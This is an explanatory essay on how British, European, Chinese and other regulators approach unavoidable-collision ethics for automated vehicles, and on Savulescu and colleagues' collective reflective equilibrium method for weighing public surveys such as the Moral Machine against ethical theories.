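The United Nations texts of June 2026 appear to leave open whom a vehicle should protect in a crash, so national governments could still decide. British public bodies have worked on the question since 2018, and one of their documents cites the Moral Machine. In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving.

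### Britain's consultation of 2018

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission are public bodies that recommend changes to the law. In 2018 a government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, asked them to review the rules for automated vehicles over three years. Their first consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), came out on 8 November, the same month that *Nature* printed the Moral Machine results.

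The Commissions gave the trolley problem eight paragraphs. They illustrated it with Foot's case and the survey finding that diverting the trolley troubles people less than pushing someone in front of it. They then wrote that society accepts that human drivers act in the heat of the moment, but that people are more concerned about how programmers will weigh competing interests in advance. The footnote to that sentence lists a magazine article, the Moral Machine website and a talk by Iyad Rahwan, who helped create the Moral Machine.

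The Commissions cited the Moral Machine as evidence of public concern, which it did not measure. Its popularity shows that the subject interests people, but they may not be worried about it. The Commissions did not report its results or use them as evidence of what the public thinks is right.

They were also wary of the more elaborate dilemmas, and quoted the law professor Ryan Calo, who called the new trolley problem "a quirky puzzle in search of a dinner party". In another footnote they said that a vehicle would not have data on a person's occupation or personal history, and that supplying it would breach privacy. On that view, the Moral Machine's choices between executives and homeless people depend on data that no vehicle should have, whatever the public prefers.

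The Commissions still considered the underlying question. They cited Bryant Walker Smith, another legal scholar, who argues that last-minute choices between lives are rare but that engineers trade one danger against another all the time. Antilock brakes without electronic stability control, for example, make fatal collisions less likely for people outside a car but may make them more likely for those inside.

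The hardest case, in the Commissions' view, sets a major risk to someone at fault against a minor risk to an innocent passer-by. They mention a motorcyclist who has lost control on a bend. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the rider is sliding towards an automated car. If the car brakes in its lane, the rider has a 60% chance of dying. If it mounts the pavement, the rider will live but a pedestrian will have a 3% chance of dying. A car that minimised expected deaths would mount the pavement. If its software also weighed fault, it would stay in its lane only if it counted the pedestrian's life as worth more than

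0.60 / 0.03 = 20

times the rider's. Someone could reject both the manoeuvre and the ratio by holding that a car may not bring danger to a bystander at all. The Moral Machine could not show how many people think this, because every death in it was certain.

The Commissions cited the engineers Johansson and Nilsson, who argue that a car can avoid such choices if it only begins manoeuvres it can complete safely. This would prevent many dilemmas that the car might cause, but not the motorcyclist's mistake.

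### Questions about ordinary driving

The Commissions asked about questions that might arise on an ordinary trip, such as whether an automated car may ever mount the pavement or break the speed limit. The government had asked them not to judge which ethical outcomes are desirable.

The Commissions also asked whether an automated vehicle may edge forward through a crowd, at some risk of injuring a pedestrian who does not move. A human driver might do this on a busy shopping street. Researchers quoted by the Commissions argue that a car must sometimes impose a small risk, because otherwise everyone would learn that it always gives way and it would never get anywhere. But the same manoeuvre would be unacceptable if the crowd had gathered around an injured person, and software may not be able to distinguish the two situations.

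The question in this case is how much danger a car may create to make progress. A trolley-style survey does not cover it, because nobody has to be harmed. Many respondents to the consultation thought the car should hand control to a human at that point, which avoids the question only if someone in the car can drive.

The Commissions' most direct question about crashes was whether developers should have to publish their "ethics policies", including any value they allocate to human lives. The Commissions were thinking of how a developer weighs lives against property damage, and what its car would do if a child ran out between parked cars.

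### Respondents who rejected the premise

Of the 115 respondents who answered this question, 71 favoured publication, 11 opposed it and 33 gave another answer, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's joint analysis of responses. The respondents included insurers, law firms, developers, cycling and road-safety groups, and private individuals.

Many respondents objected to giving cars an ethics policy. The software developer Wayve said it could not put a value on human life. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, an insurers' research centre, opposed any system that assigned different values to different lives. Cycling UK wanted regulators to keep cars off the road until the cars had proved highly reliable at avoiding collisions. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, said the trolley problem has no single right answer, and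 doubted that buyers should choose a car's ethical system "alongside the paint colour and interior trim".

Others accepted that someone must set priorities but did not want manufacturers to do it. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, feared that companies would compete by offering to sacrifice other road users to protect the driver. The academic Charles Fox reported informal talks with a car maker that was interested in programming its cars to match its assertive, masculine brand. The developer FiveAI wanted the government to set industry-wide principles that reflected "public values", such as giving people priority over animals. The National Franchised Dealers Association, by contrast, preferred to let customers and competition decide.

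These figures measure British opinion no better than the Moral Machine does, because respondents chose to take part and many had a commercial interest in the outcome. The consultation was better in that it let respondents explain why they thought the question was wrong. A forced choice would have required Wayve and Cycling UK to pick a victim, and their objection would not have been recorded.

When asked whether regulators should audit the data used to train vehicles, a group from the University of York recommended seriously considering the German commission's ban on weighing personal characteristics. Fox, however, cited early research suggesting that elderly pedestrians may be more assertive at crossings because they expect drivers to give way. A car that took age into account might therefore predict their movements better and hit fewer of them.

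A rule could deal with this by separating prediction from choice. It might allow a car to slow down because an old man seems likely to step out, but forbid it to steer towards him because he is old. The distinction would be hard to enforce when the same software both predicts and chooses. FiveAI suggested instead tolerating differences between groups as long as every group received a minimum level of safety.

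### The final report of 2022

The Commissions held two more consultations, which drew 109 and 117 responses, and made their recommendations in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). By then their main ethical question was how safe an automated vehicle has to be before it may drive itself. They had offered three possible standards, and 89 respondents gave a view:

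- 24 wanted vehicles to be safer than the average human driver;
- 22 wanted them to be as safe as a competent and careful driver;
- 5 wanted them to be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- 38 proposed a variation or something else.

The average driver is a much lower standard than the careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, drugged, exhausted or disqualified. The Commissions were concerned that if a vehicle only had to beat the average, regulators would have to treat an occasional crash of the kind a drunk driver causes as acceptable. Society does not accept such crashes from human drivers. In England and Wales, courts imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving.

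The Commissions thus inferred what the public would accept from how the country punishes bad driving. Criminal penalties have one advantage over a survey as evidence, since imprisoning people costs money and a legislature has to defend it. But those penalties reflect anger at people who chose to drink or speed, and the public may feel differently about a machine that made no such choice.

Nobody in the consultation argued that economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries. The Commissions held that how much remaining risk the public should accept is a political question. They did not pick a standard themselves, but recommended that the transport secretary publish one that compares automated vehicles with human drivers in Great Britain. On this point they drew on consultation responses, crash statistics and criminal law, and did not rely on any trolley-style verdict.

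The Commissions expected the standard to protect particular groups as well as road users overall, and wanted no existing group of road users to face greater risk than it does now. Transport for London had told them that in 2019 the city recorded 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, compared with 575 among car occupants. The Commissions also pointed to the transport secretary's duty under equality law to have due regard to eliminating discrimination, including by age, disability, race and sex. That duty applies to public authorities and does not directly restrict what software may take into account.

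The Commissions came closest to discussing unavoidable collisions when they considered extremely rare situations, such as an aircraft landing on a motorway. The authority that approves a vehicle would have to judge whether a known but rare danger is acceptable, considering all the vehicle's risks together. It would have little crash data. The Commissions cite a RAND Corporation calculation that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it caused 20% fewer deaths than American drivers. Choices between victims are rarer than fatal crashes, so test driving could not reveal a pattern in them. The authority would have to rely on simulations and the manufacturer's explanation.

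The Commissions rejected a complete digital rule book because nobody can foresee every situation. They recommended a forum where developers, regulators and the public could discuss how road rules apply to automated driving. Of the 75 respondents who commented on that idea, 71 agreed and none disagreed.

### A published list of priorities

The government also sought advice from its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which interviewed 32 experts from industry, universities and the public sector. Two professors, the software engineer John McDermid and the technology-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, helped shape the recommendations. The result, the UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), is advisory and does not mention the trolley problem or the Moral Machine.

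The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation proposed that each manufacturer write a "Safe and Ethical Operating Concept" setting out constraints on the vehicle's behaviour and their order of priority when they conflict. The document would cover unavoidable emergencies, including the priority given to vulnerable road users. The vehicle must not discriminate unfairly. The regulator would review the document, and the public could read it. A manufacturer would have to submit a new safety report if it later changed its priorities in a way that might shift danger from one class of road user to another.

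The CDEI gave a short example with eight constraints. Two of them are to avoid colliding with any object and to stay on the road, though the car may leave the road to reduce the overall risk if it can do so without a collision. If a child runs out in front of a car that cannot stop in time, the car may swerve onto the verge if it is empty. If a pensioner is standing there, the exception does not apply and the car brakes on the road. The result would be the same if the child and the pensioner swapped places.

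The example also shows how easily a priority list goes wrong. It ranks avoiding a collision above avoiding discomfort or harm to passengers. The CDEI had an emergency stop in mind, but read literally, the list would require a car to injure its passenger to avoid hitting a rubbish bin. The CDEI offered the list only as an illustration and expected manufacturers to develop their own. It did not say how a car should choose if it would hit a person on every available path.

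The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation accepted that a vehicle might identify children or wheelchair users to keep them safe, provided that the manufacturer reported this and outsiders could examine the effects. It also proposed an advisory committee of experts and lay members to consider, among other things, whether vulnerable road users should be treated differently.

### From recommendation to statute

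In August 2022 the UK government accepted the case for a new legal framework. According to SCL's *UK government issues response to Law Commissions' report on self-driving vehicles* (2022), it believed that self-driving vehicles should meet the same high standard of behaviour that people expect of human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, written to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use improves road safety. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the statement in June 2025.

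The Act contains no rule on choosing between victims and no equivalent of the European ban on weighing personal characteristics. The standard of a careful and competent driver is a good guide to what a car should do before an emergency, such as how fast to pass a line of parked vans. It gives little guidance once the car can no longer avoid hitting someone, because two careful drivers might react differently at that point. The safety principles could fill this gap, since the Act leaves their detail to the minister.

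### What British researchers asked the public instead

The CDEI supported its chapter on public trust with a survey of 4,860 people about comfort and accountability, conducted by Driverless Futures?, a British social science project. Small majorities said they would be uncomfortable using a self-driving vehicle (58%) or sharing the road with one (55%). Larger majorities agreed that companies must be able to explain what their vehicles did (91%) and that investigators must receive all the data after a collision (92%).

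The CDEI used the figures on comfort to show public concern, and the questions suited that purpose much better than the Moral Machine suited the Law Commissions' sentence. The figures on explanation and data come closer to showing what the public thinks is right. They are also larger than any majority in the Moral Machine for saving one kind of person over another. However, the statements mentioned no drawbacks, and it is easy to agree that companies should explain themselves. Witnesses to a parliamentary committee, whose evidence the Commissions had described in 2018, feared that requiring more explanation could worsen performance. Respondents might be less united if they were told that an explainable car would crash more often.

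When asked to choose, 68% preferred that companies publish full details of how their systems work, and 12% preferred to let companies keep the details private. This result is stronger than the 91% because respondents had to reject an alternative.

The CDEI considered surveys insufficient and recommended that the government commission public dialogue on how the risks and benefits of automated vehicles are distributed, how to balance learning from accidents with holding companies to account, and how much a vehicle's decisions need explaining. It wanted officials to consult groups at risk of being left out, such as disabled people. The list of subjects did not include whom a car should hit, but a discussion of how to distribute risk would soon reach similar disagreements. For example, a cyclist could ask why car occupants should gain most from the technology.

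A privately funded British project, Ethical Roads, proposed a way to turn such discussions into instructions for vehicles. Its final report is Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by humans* (2023). Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* explains that the project starts from the view that software cannot work out the ethical principles behind its own behaviour and therefore needs "ethical goal functions", which express what society expects of a vehicle. Regulators would oversee these goals, and the communities where the vehicles operate would help set them through inclusive deliberation.

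This gives people more influence than a survey does, because they help decide which goals matter before anyone turns those goals into options. But two neighbouring towns might set different goals, a problem that a national survey avoids. A car driving from one town to the other would need a rule for the boundary, and the regulator would have to decide how much local variation to allow.

### China's safety standard of 2026

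China's market regulator and its standards agency have approved the country's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, which will take effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard covers automation levels 3 and 4. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no human input within a designated environment.

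The system must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same driving, and avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. A level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the car must carry out a planned manoeuvre that brings it to the safest possible state.

China Daily's account does not mention a survey, a public consultation or a rule about whom to protect when a collision is unavoidable, though the standard may contain clauses that the news report left out. The reported safety test covers passengers and other road users without ranking them, so a car programmed to protect its occupants first could pass or fail depending on what an official considers an "unnecessary" risk. A manufacturer could argue that any risk its car imposes on a pedestrian is necessary if the only alternative is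 to injure the passenger. The European rule on people outside the vehicle does not allow that argument.

### France and South Korea under shared rules

France still makes its own traffic law, but the 2022 EU regulation sets the same limits on crash behaviour there as in Germany and every other member state.

South Korea is outside the EU but, like France and the United Kingdom, belongs to the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. It can therefore choose to apply UN Regulation No. 185 once the regulation takes effect. The regulation has no known rule on choosing between potential victims.

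South Korea's transport ministry also issued an ethics document in 2020, as did France's digital ethics committee in 2021 and China's science ministry in 2025. A full comparison of national attitudes would have to include these advisory documents, because they contain reasons that binding rules lack.

### Do the clusters predict the rules?

The Moral Machine put the United Kingdom in its Western cluster, France in the Southern, and China and South Korea in the Eastern. If each country's rules followed its respondents' verdicts, French rules would favour the young most, Chinese and South Korean rules would favour them least, and British rules would most favour letting a car stay on course.

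The binding rules do not follow the survey clusters. If they did, France would have the strongest protection for the young, but the regulation in force there forbids a car to weigh age when lives are at risk. Germany is in a different cluster and follows the same regulation. Britain and China are also in different clusters, yet the British Act refers to careful and competent drivers and the Chinese standard to qualified and attentive ones, which is nearly the same idea. UN officials use a similar benchmark.

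EU membership explains the match between France and Germany better than moral psychology does. Regulators elsewhere also have practical reasons to agree, since manufacturers want to sell the same car in many countries and drafters read one another's work. In Britain, the CDEI's sample constraints do fit the prediction, because they require a car to stay on the road unless it can leave without a collision. But an engineer in any country might write that requirement for ordinary safety reasons.

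This comparison cannot prove that public attitudes have no influence. A rule that does not cover age neither follows nor contradicts a preference about it, and a weak effect could not be detected in so few countries. Countries may also differ for good reasons that the clusters do not capture. HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle-testing company, told the Law Commissions that countries should agree on common tests but decide for themselves which results are acceptable. It mentioned current traffic dangers, expected economic and social gains, and people's willingness to engage with the technology. A country with very dangerous roads might reasonably accept a car that Britain would reject, even if people in both countries agreed about whom a car should spare.

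| Text | Who was consulted | Trolley-style survey cited | Unavoidable collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commissions' consultation paper, 2018 | Anyone who wished to respond | Moral Machine, to show public concern | Asked for views, proposed no rule |
| Law Commissions' final report, 2022 | Anyone, in three rounds | None in the discussion of how safe is safe enough | Rare dangers judged against a standard set by ministers |
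| CDEI report, 2022 | 32 experts | None | Manufacturers set priorities and publish them |
| EU regulation as it applies in France, 2022 | A technical committee gave its opinion | None | No weighing by personal characteristics; people outside not ranked below occupants |
| Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | The Law Commissions' consultations came first | None | No rule on choosing between victims |
| Chinese safety standard, 2026 | Not reported | None reported | No rule on victims reported |

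## Proposals to use surveys as one input among several

None of the national texts contains a procedure for deciding how much weight a trolley-style verdict deserves. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose one in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They first sketched it in 2019, soon after the Moral Machine results came out, and they use those results as their test case. They think a government should neither copy public preferences into software nor ignore them. The earlier proposal to aggregate votes would have a car act on the public's preferences directly, whereas this one would have people first examine each preference and accept it only if they had a reason to.

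### Why neither surveys nor theories are enough

Savulescu and colleagues object to adopting whichever preferences are strongest, because the ranking varies from place to place. Moral Machine users in the Eastern cluster cared more about sparing lawful pedestrians than about sparing the young. A strong preference can also be prejudiced, and the support of a large majority would not make it a good rule. Moral Machine did not include choices between compatriots and foreigners, but smaller trolley studies have found that many people favour compatriots and that some discriminate by race, class or disability.

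Moral theory alone is not enough either, because the theories disagree. In the classic trolley case, utilitarians would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results, would not divert it. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give each of the six people a 50% chance of survival. The theories also depend partly on philosophers' own reactions to cases. A government that relied on those reactions and ignored the public's would risk what Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few".

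*Reflective Equilibrium* argues that the public is a better source of judgements about cases than philosophers, whose commitment to principles can bias their answers. For example, someone who has long argued for utilitarianism may find it hard to react to a trolley case independently of that theory.

### The four steps

The method adapts reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls outlined in 1951. In Rawls's version, a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues start from the public's judgements instead of one person's, and they aim for a policy rather than a complete moral outlook.

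1. **Gather attitudes.** Researchers run large surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries, in which a small group discusses the question at length.
2. **Screen them.** Researchers discard answers that depend on a passing mood or on the order or wording of the questions. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and resemble the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what people do.
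3. **Test the rest against rival theories.** Deliberators ask whether each preference fits the main ethical theories and relevant guidelines. The more of these support a preference, the stronger its claim.
4. **Draft a policy.** Policymakers and experts turn the results into a proposal for the ordinary democratic process.

Comparing survey answers with behaviour can be important because the two can differ widely. In surveys that Savulescu and colleagues cite, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so.

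In Rawls's method, both the principles and the judgements can change, but in the 2021 version of the collective method, deliberators keep the theories fixed and only ask how well each preference fits them. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes a process closer to Rawls's, in which deliberators sometimes modify the theories and sometimes the intuitions, but concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how they should choose. For example, if the public wants to save the larger group and a theory forbids it, the method does not yet determine whether to revise the preference or the theory.

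The third step depends on agreement among theories, which differs from public moral consensus because several theories could support a preference that most people reject.

### Saving the greater number

Savulescu and colleagues work through the preference for saving more lives with three theories. Utilitarianism supports it, because more survivors usually means more well-being. So does contractualism, which in their simplified version asks what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person in the dilemma they would turn out to be. If five people are on one side and one is on the other, each person's chance of surviving is

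save the larger group: 5/6 ≈ 83%

toss a coin: 1/2 = 50%.

Savulescu and colleagues present the Kantian approach as refusing to trade one person's rights for the good of others. The philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can rescue either one person or five should toss a coin. In an earlier study that Savulescu helped to conduct, however, 107 of 109 participants would save the five, and only two would toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the preference for saving more people has a strong claim to shape policy because two theories and the public support it.

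The veil calculation gives everyone an equal chance of being any of the six. The German ethics commission's argument from vaccination had a similar condition, and cyclists, who usually travel alone, could object that they do not meet that condition. Contractualists would answer that the veil hides whether someone is a cyclist. This reply preserves the calculation, but under it real cyclists would have to accept extra danger because of a choice they would have made without knowing who they were.

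Counting the theories that support a rule also leaves out their legal force. Two philosophical theories in favour of saving more lives would not entitle the German parliament to disregard the constitution's dignity clause.

### Age and social status

Utilitarians would usually save the younger person, who has more life ahead. Contractualists probably would too. In an example by Savulescu, a 20-year-old can expect to live another 60 years and a 60-year-old another 20. Someone with an equal chance of being either can expect the following number of further years:

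save the younger: 0.5 × 60 = 30

save the older: 0.5 × 20 = 10

toss a coin: 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 20.

People do not seem to reason by this arithmetic, under which even a year's difference would be decisive. In the study of 109 people, participants choosing between two infants favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin if one would live 40 years and the other 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that it might therefore be right to save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old but to toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They leave the policy on age to further deliberation.

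In 2025 Savulescu considered a harder case, a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years. Respondents to a survey on ventilators strongly favoured the younger patient in such cases. Utilitarianism does not support this preference, since the benefit is the same for both patients. Savulescu appeals instead to desert, arguing that the younger person has had less life and so deserves more. If deliberators may add a principle whenever a popular verdict lacks support, they will rarely have to reject a popular verdict. But Savulescu also sets out an opposing principle, John Harris's "fair innings", by which everyone below about 70 or 80 has an equal claim, and does not treat the question as settled.

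| Preference | Kantian approach | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Conclusion of Savulescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| The young | Against | For | Probably for | Perhaps count large differences only |
| Women | Against | Against | Against | Reject, however popular |
| People without a disability | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Gather more evidence |

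The preference about disability comes from the study of 109 people, because the Moral Machine did not include disability. The example of very severe disability is permanent unconsciousness, which matters when hospitals allocate organs, but a car will hardly ever encounter a permanently unconscious pedestrian.

Savulescu and colleagues do not apply their steps to preferences based on social status, but Kantians would reject the preference for saving executives over homeless people. The other two theories give less reliable grounds for rejecting it. Homeless people tend to die younger, so counting expected years of life left, which favours a 20-year-old over a 60-year-old, would also favour the executive. A utilitarian could answer that such a rule would cause fear and resentment, but that prediction might be wrong.

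The screening step handles status more convincingly. The preference for executives largely disappeared once people could say that status should not count, so a careful screener would discard that preference. A better survey revealed this flaw in the first survey, and moral theory might have missed it.

### When public attitudes should count for more

Savulescu and colleagues argue that public attitudes deserve much more weight where reasonable people disagree than where the main ethical theories agree. The popularity of saving women over men, for example, is irrelevant if that preference is wrong under all the main theories. When the theories conflict, none can settle the matter alone. A widespread intuition that shows no sign of bias is then some evidence of what is right, and in a democracy a policy's fit with public preferences counts in its favour.

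The survey therefore has little effect on two of the results. The method would reject the preference for women whatever the public thought. Even without the Moral Machine, it would probably support saving more lives, because two of the three theories already support it and the smaller study found almost no dissent. Public attitudes could decide the question of age, where the theories conflict.

The method has the least to offer when some theories support a widespread preference and others reject it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for such cases. They suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views, but this would count public opinion twice, first as the preference being tested and again in weighting the theories that are supposed to test it. Suppose one theory supports a majority preference and two reject it. With equal weights, the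 preference loses by two to one. If the supporting theory gets a weight of 0.6 for matching public opinion and the others get 0.2 each, the preference wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The surveys on age are also unstable. Paulo and colleagues list the figures from Bigman and Gray's studies:

| Share who would favour | Two answers only | Equal treatment added | Equal treatment reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
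| Children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |

A majority preferred saving more lives in every version, but the majority for saving children disappeared once participants could choose another answer. Savulescu and colleagues nevertheless treat all nine Moral Machine preferences as robust, because pictures and written descriptions produced the same results and no demographic group reversed a preference. Neither check shows what users would have done with a third answer. By the method's own standards, researchers should have run a better survey on age before testing that preference against theories.

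### What surveys can tell a regulator

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad and colleagues treat surveys as evidence of public acceptance. They want policy experts to decide ethical trade-offs and reject a referendum. But they argue that experts need to know what citizens prefer, whether they adopt those preferences or have to explain why they did not.

Awad and colleagues give jaywalking as an example of where backlash is likely. The consulting firm KPMG ranked the Netherlands, Singapore, the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom as the five countries readiest for automated vehicles. Moral Machine users in the first two preferred more strongly to spare lawful pedestrians than users in the other three. Awad and colleagues expect that a rule protecting law-abiding people at jaywalkers' expense would be widely acceptable in the Netherlands and Singapore but might anger people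 in the other three countries.

This hypothesis is worth testing, but a weaker preference for a rule is not the same as anger at it. A regulator worried about backlash could commission a study in its own country of how people judge collisions with jaywalkers, modelled on the one in which Meder and colleagues asked people to judge a car after it had hit someone.

Awad and colleagues also think citizens' preferences could break ties between experts. Their example in Behavioral Scientist is the German commission's contradictory guidance on reducing the number of victims. Bonnefon, whom Paulo and colleagues quote, thought it "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences" when the specialists disagreed. This is a good case for the proposal because survey responses are most consistent on the number of victims. But the commission's members disagreed partly about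 what human dignity permits, and a survey cannot settle how a court should read the constitution.

Surveys are less useful for deciding how to distribute risk. Awad and colleagues imagine that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Automated cars would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists under one program, and one passenger and 19 cyclists under another. Both programs reduce deaths from 100 to 20, but the second saves only one cyclist. The researchers acknowledge that Moral Machine data do not show which program is better, and offer the data as a starting point for further experiments.

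Some critics fear that asking about fatal dilemmas will frighten people away from automated vehicles. Awad and colleagues compared the attitudes of people who had already seen such dilemmas with those of people who had not, and also measured the effect of seeing one for the first time. They found no statistical evidence of harm.

Awad and colleagues consider what human drivers do in a crash irrelevant, because engineers can program a car to do what people judge best "from the comfort of an armchair". Savulescu and colleagues, by contrast, want to correct people's stated preferences by looking at their actions. The 2016 surveys show why this is difficult. Respondents praised the car that would sacrifice its passengers but preferred to buy one that would protect them. If sales confirmed that preference, correcting for behaviour would seem to favour the protective car. Yet Savulescu and colleagues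 say that governments may use incentives or even coercion to get people into more ethical cars. They need a rule for when behaviour reveals a person's real values and when it reveals a temptation that the law should restrain.

### Is the experiment a basis for policymaking?

Dewitt and colleagues state in the title of their March 2019 letter to *Nature* that the Moral Machine is no basis for policymaking. If "basis" means that a rule could follow directly from the results, the defenders agree with them. Savulescu and colleagues say that survey preferences cannot directly inform policy, and the Moral Machine team says in *Behavioral Scientist* that nobody should translate them directly into policy or code.

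A stricter view is that the results should carry no weight. The collective method is compatible with this view, because its screening step requires a representative sample and ample time to reflect, and the Moral Machine guaranteed neither. Savulescu and colleagues argue that the size of the dataset reduces the sampling problem, since thousands of older people and women took part. But those participants still chose to visit the site. A regulator could apply the screening step strictly, discard the Moral Machine data and use the method with a better survey.

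Even a better survey would not satisfy critics who, like the writers in The Conversation, want the public to take part in the decision. Savulescu and colleagues partly meet this demand by including citizens' juries, but only when feasible. The juries report before the experts deliberate, and a relatively small group then settles the proposal, which Savulescu and colleagues consider unavoidable for technically complex policy. The public dialogues that British advisers recommended could supply the same kind of input, but their participants would also have no power to reject the result and would have to rely on parliament to do so.

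### Who does the screening?

Some of the screening is technical. For example, anyone with the data can check whether question order changed the answers. But deciding that a preference is a prejudice requires a moral judgement, and the result can depend on who makes it.

Disability is the clearest example. Participants in the study of 109 people favoured people without a disability even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues note that someone who regards disability as a mere difference would see this preference as prejudice and might screen it out before the theories are applied. A person who regards disability as a disadvantage would keep the preference for the next step. The two could therefore recommend different policies from the same data.

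Expert judgements, the natural alternative to survey responses, have similar weaknesses. Paulo and colleagues cite research by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise reduces the influence of order and wording on moral judgements. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, a 2021 article, warns that deferring to supposed ethical experts can also entrench prejudice.

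For *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) contacted nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and analysed the answers of 457. Each judged ordinary traffic situations, described in writing or shown on video, in which humans drove and nobody died. The scholars' preferred moral theories made no significant difference to how they weighed a driver's character, rule-following and whether there was a collision. Cecchini and colleagues see this as a sign that experts can agree on how automated cars should behave.

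Ethicists who watched videos rated drivers who obeyed traffic rules more highly than drivers who broke them, while ethicists who read descriptions rated the rule-breakers more highly. A screener would discard public answers that changed with the format like this. The study did not test judgements about fatal crashes, but it gives a reason to check experts' intuitions in the same way as everyone else's.

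A mixed panel would help, and Savulescu and colleagues list lawyers, scientists, marginalised groups and ordinary citizens among the possible deliberators. But when they applied the method to cars, the three philosophers judged the data, chose the theories and drew the conclusions themselves. They offer this application as an illustration and acknowledge that they left out other relevant theories. A ministry using the method could publish its list of theories and its reason for discarding each preference, so that people who disagreed with the screeners could see which decisions they disputed.

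### Where the method is in use

The method's known applications are in medicine. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, published in March 2026, discusses trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It describes how Grimwade and colleagues applied the method by surveying experts and British citizens.

Singapore has made the largest investment. According to National University of Singapore's *CREPSING*, the education ministry is providing almost 3.9 million Singapore dollars from November 2024 to October 2029 for a project led by Savulescu. The researchers plan to work with the leaders of national health programmes on policies for genetic medicine. The project is closer to official use than a philosophy article is, but it is still university research, and agencies do not have to adopt the results. According to a job advertisement posted by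 Bauer (2026) in *Job*, the university also runs a broader national programme that is built on collective reflective equilibrium and includes artificial intelligence.

No vehicle regulator is known to have used the method. A regulator in the European Union that did so would have limited freedom to act on the results. If deliberators decided that a car should spare a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old, the type-approval regulation would still forbid the car to weigh their ages. The regulation would allow them to recommend that a car save the greater number. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does not ban weighing age, so ministers there could put both age and numbers to a panel.
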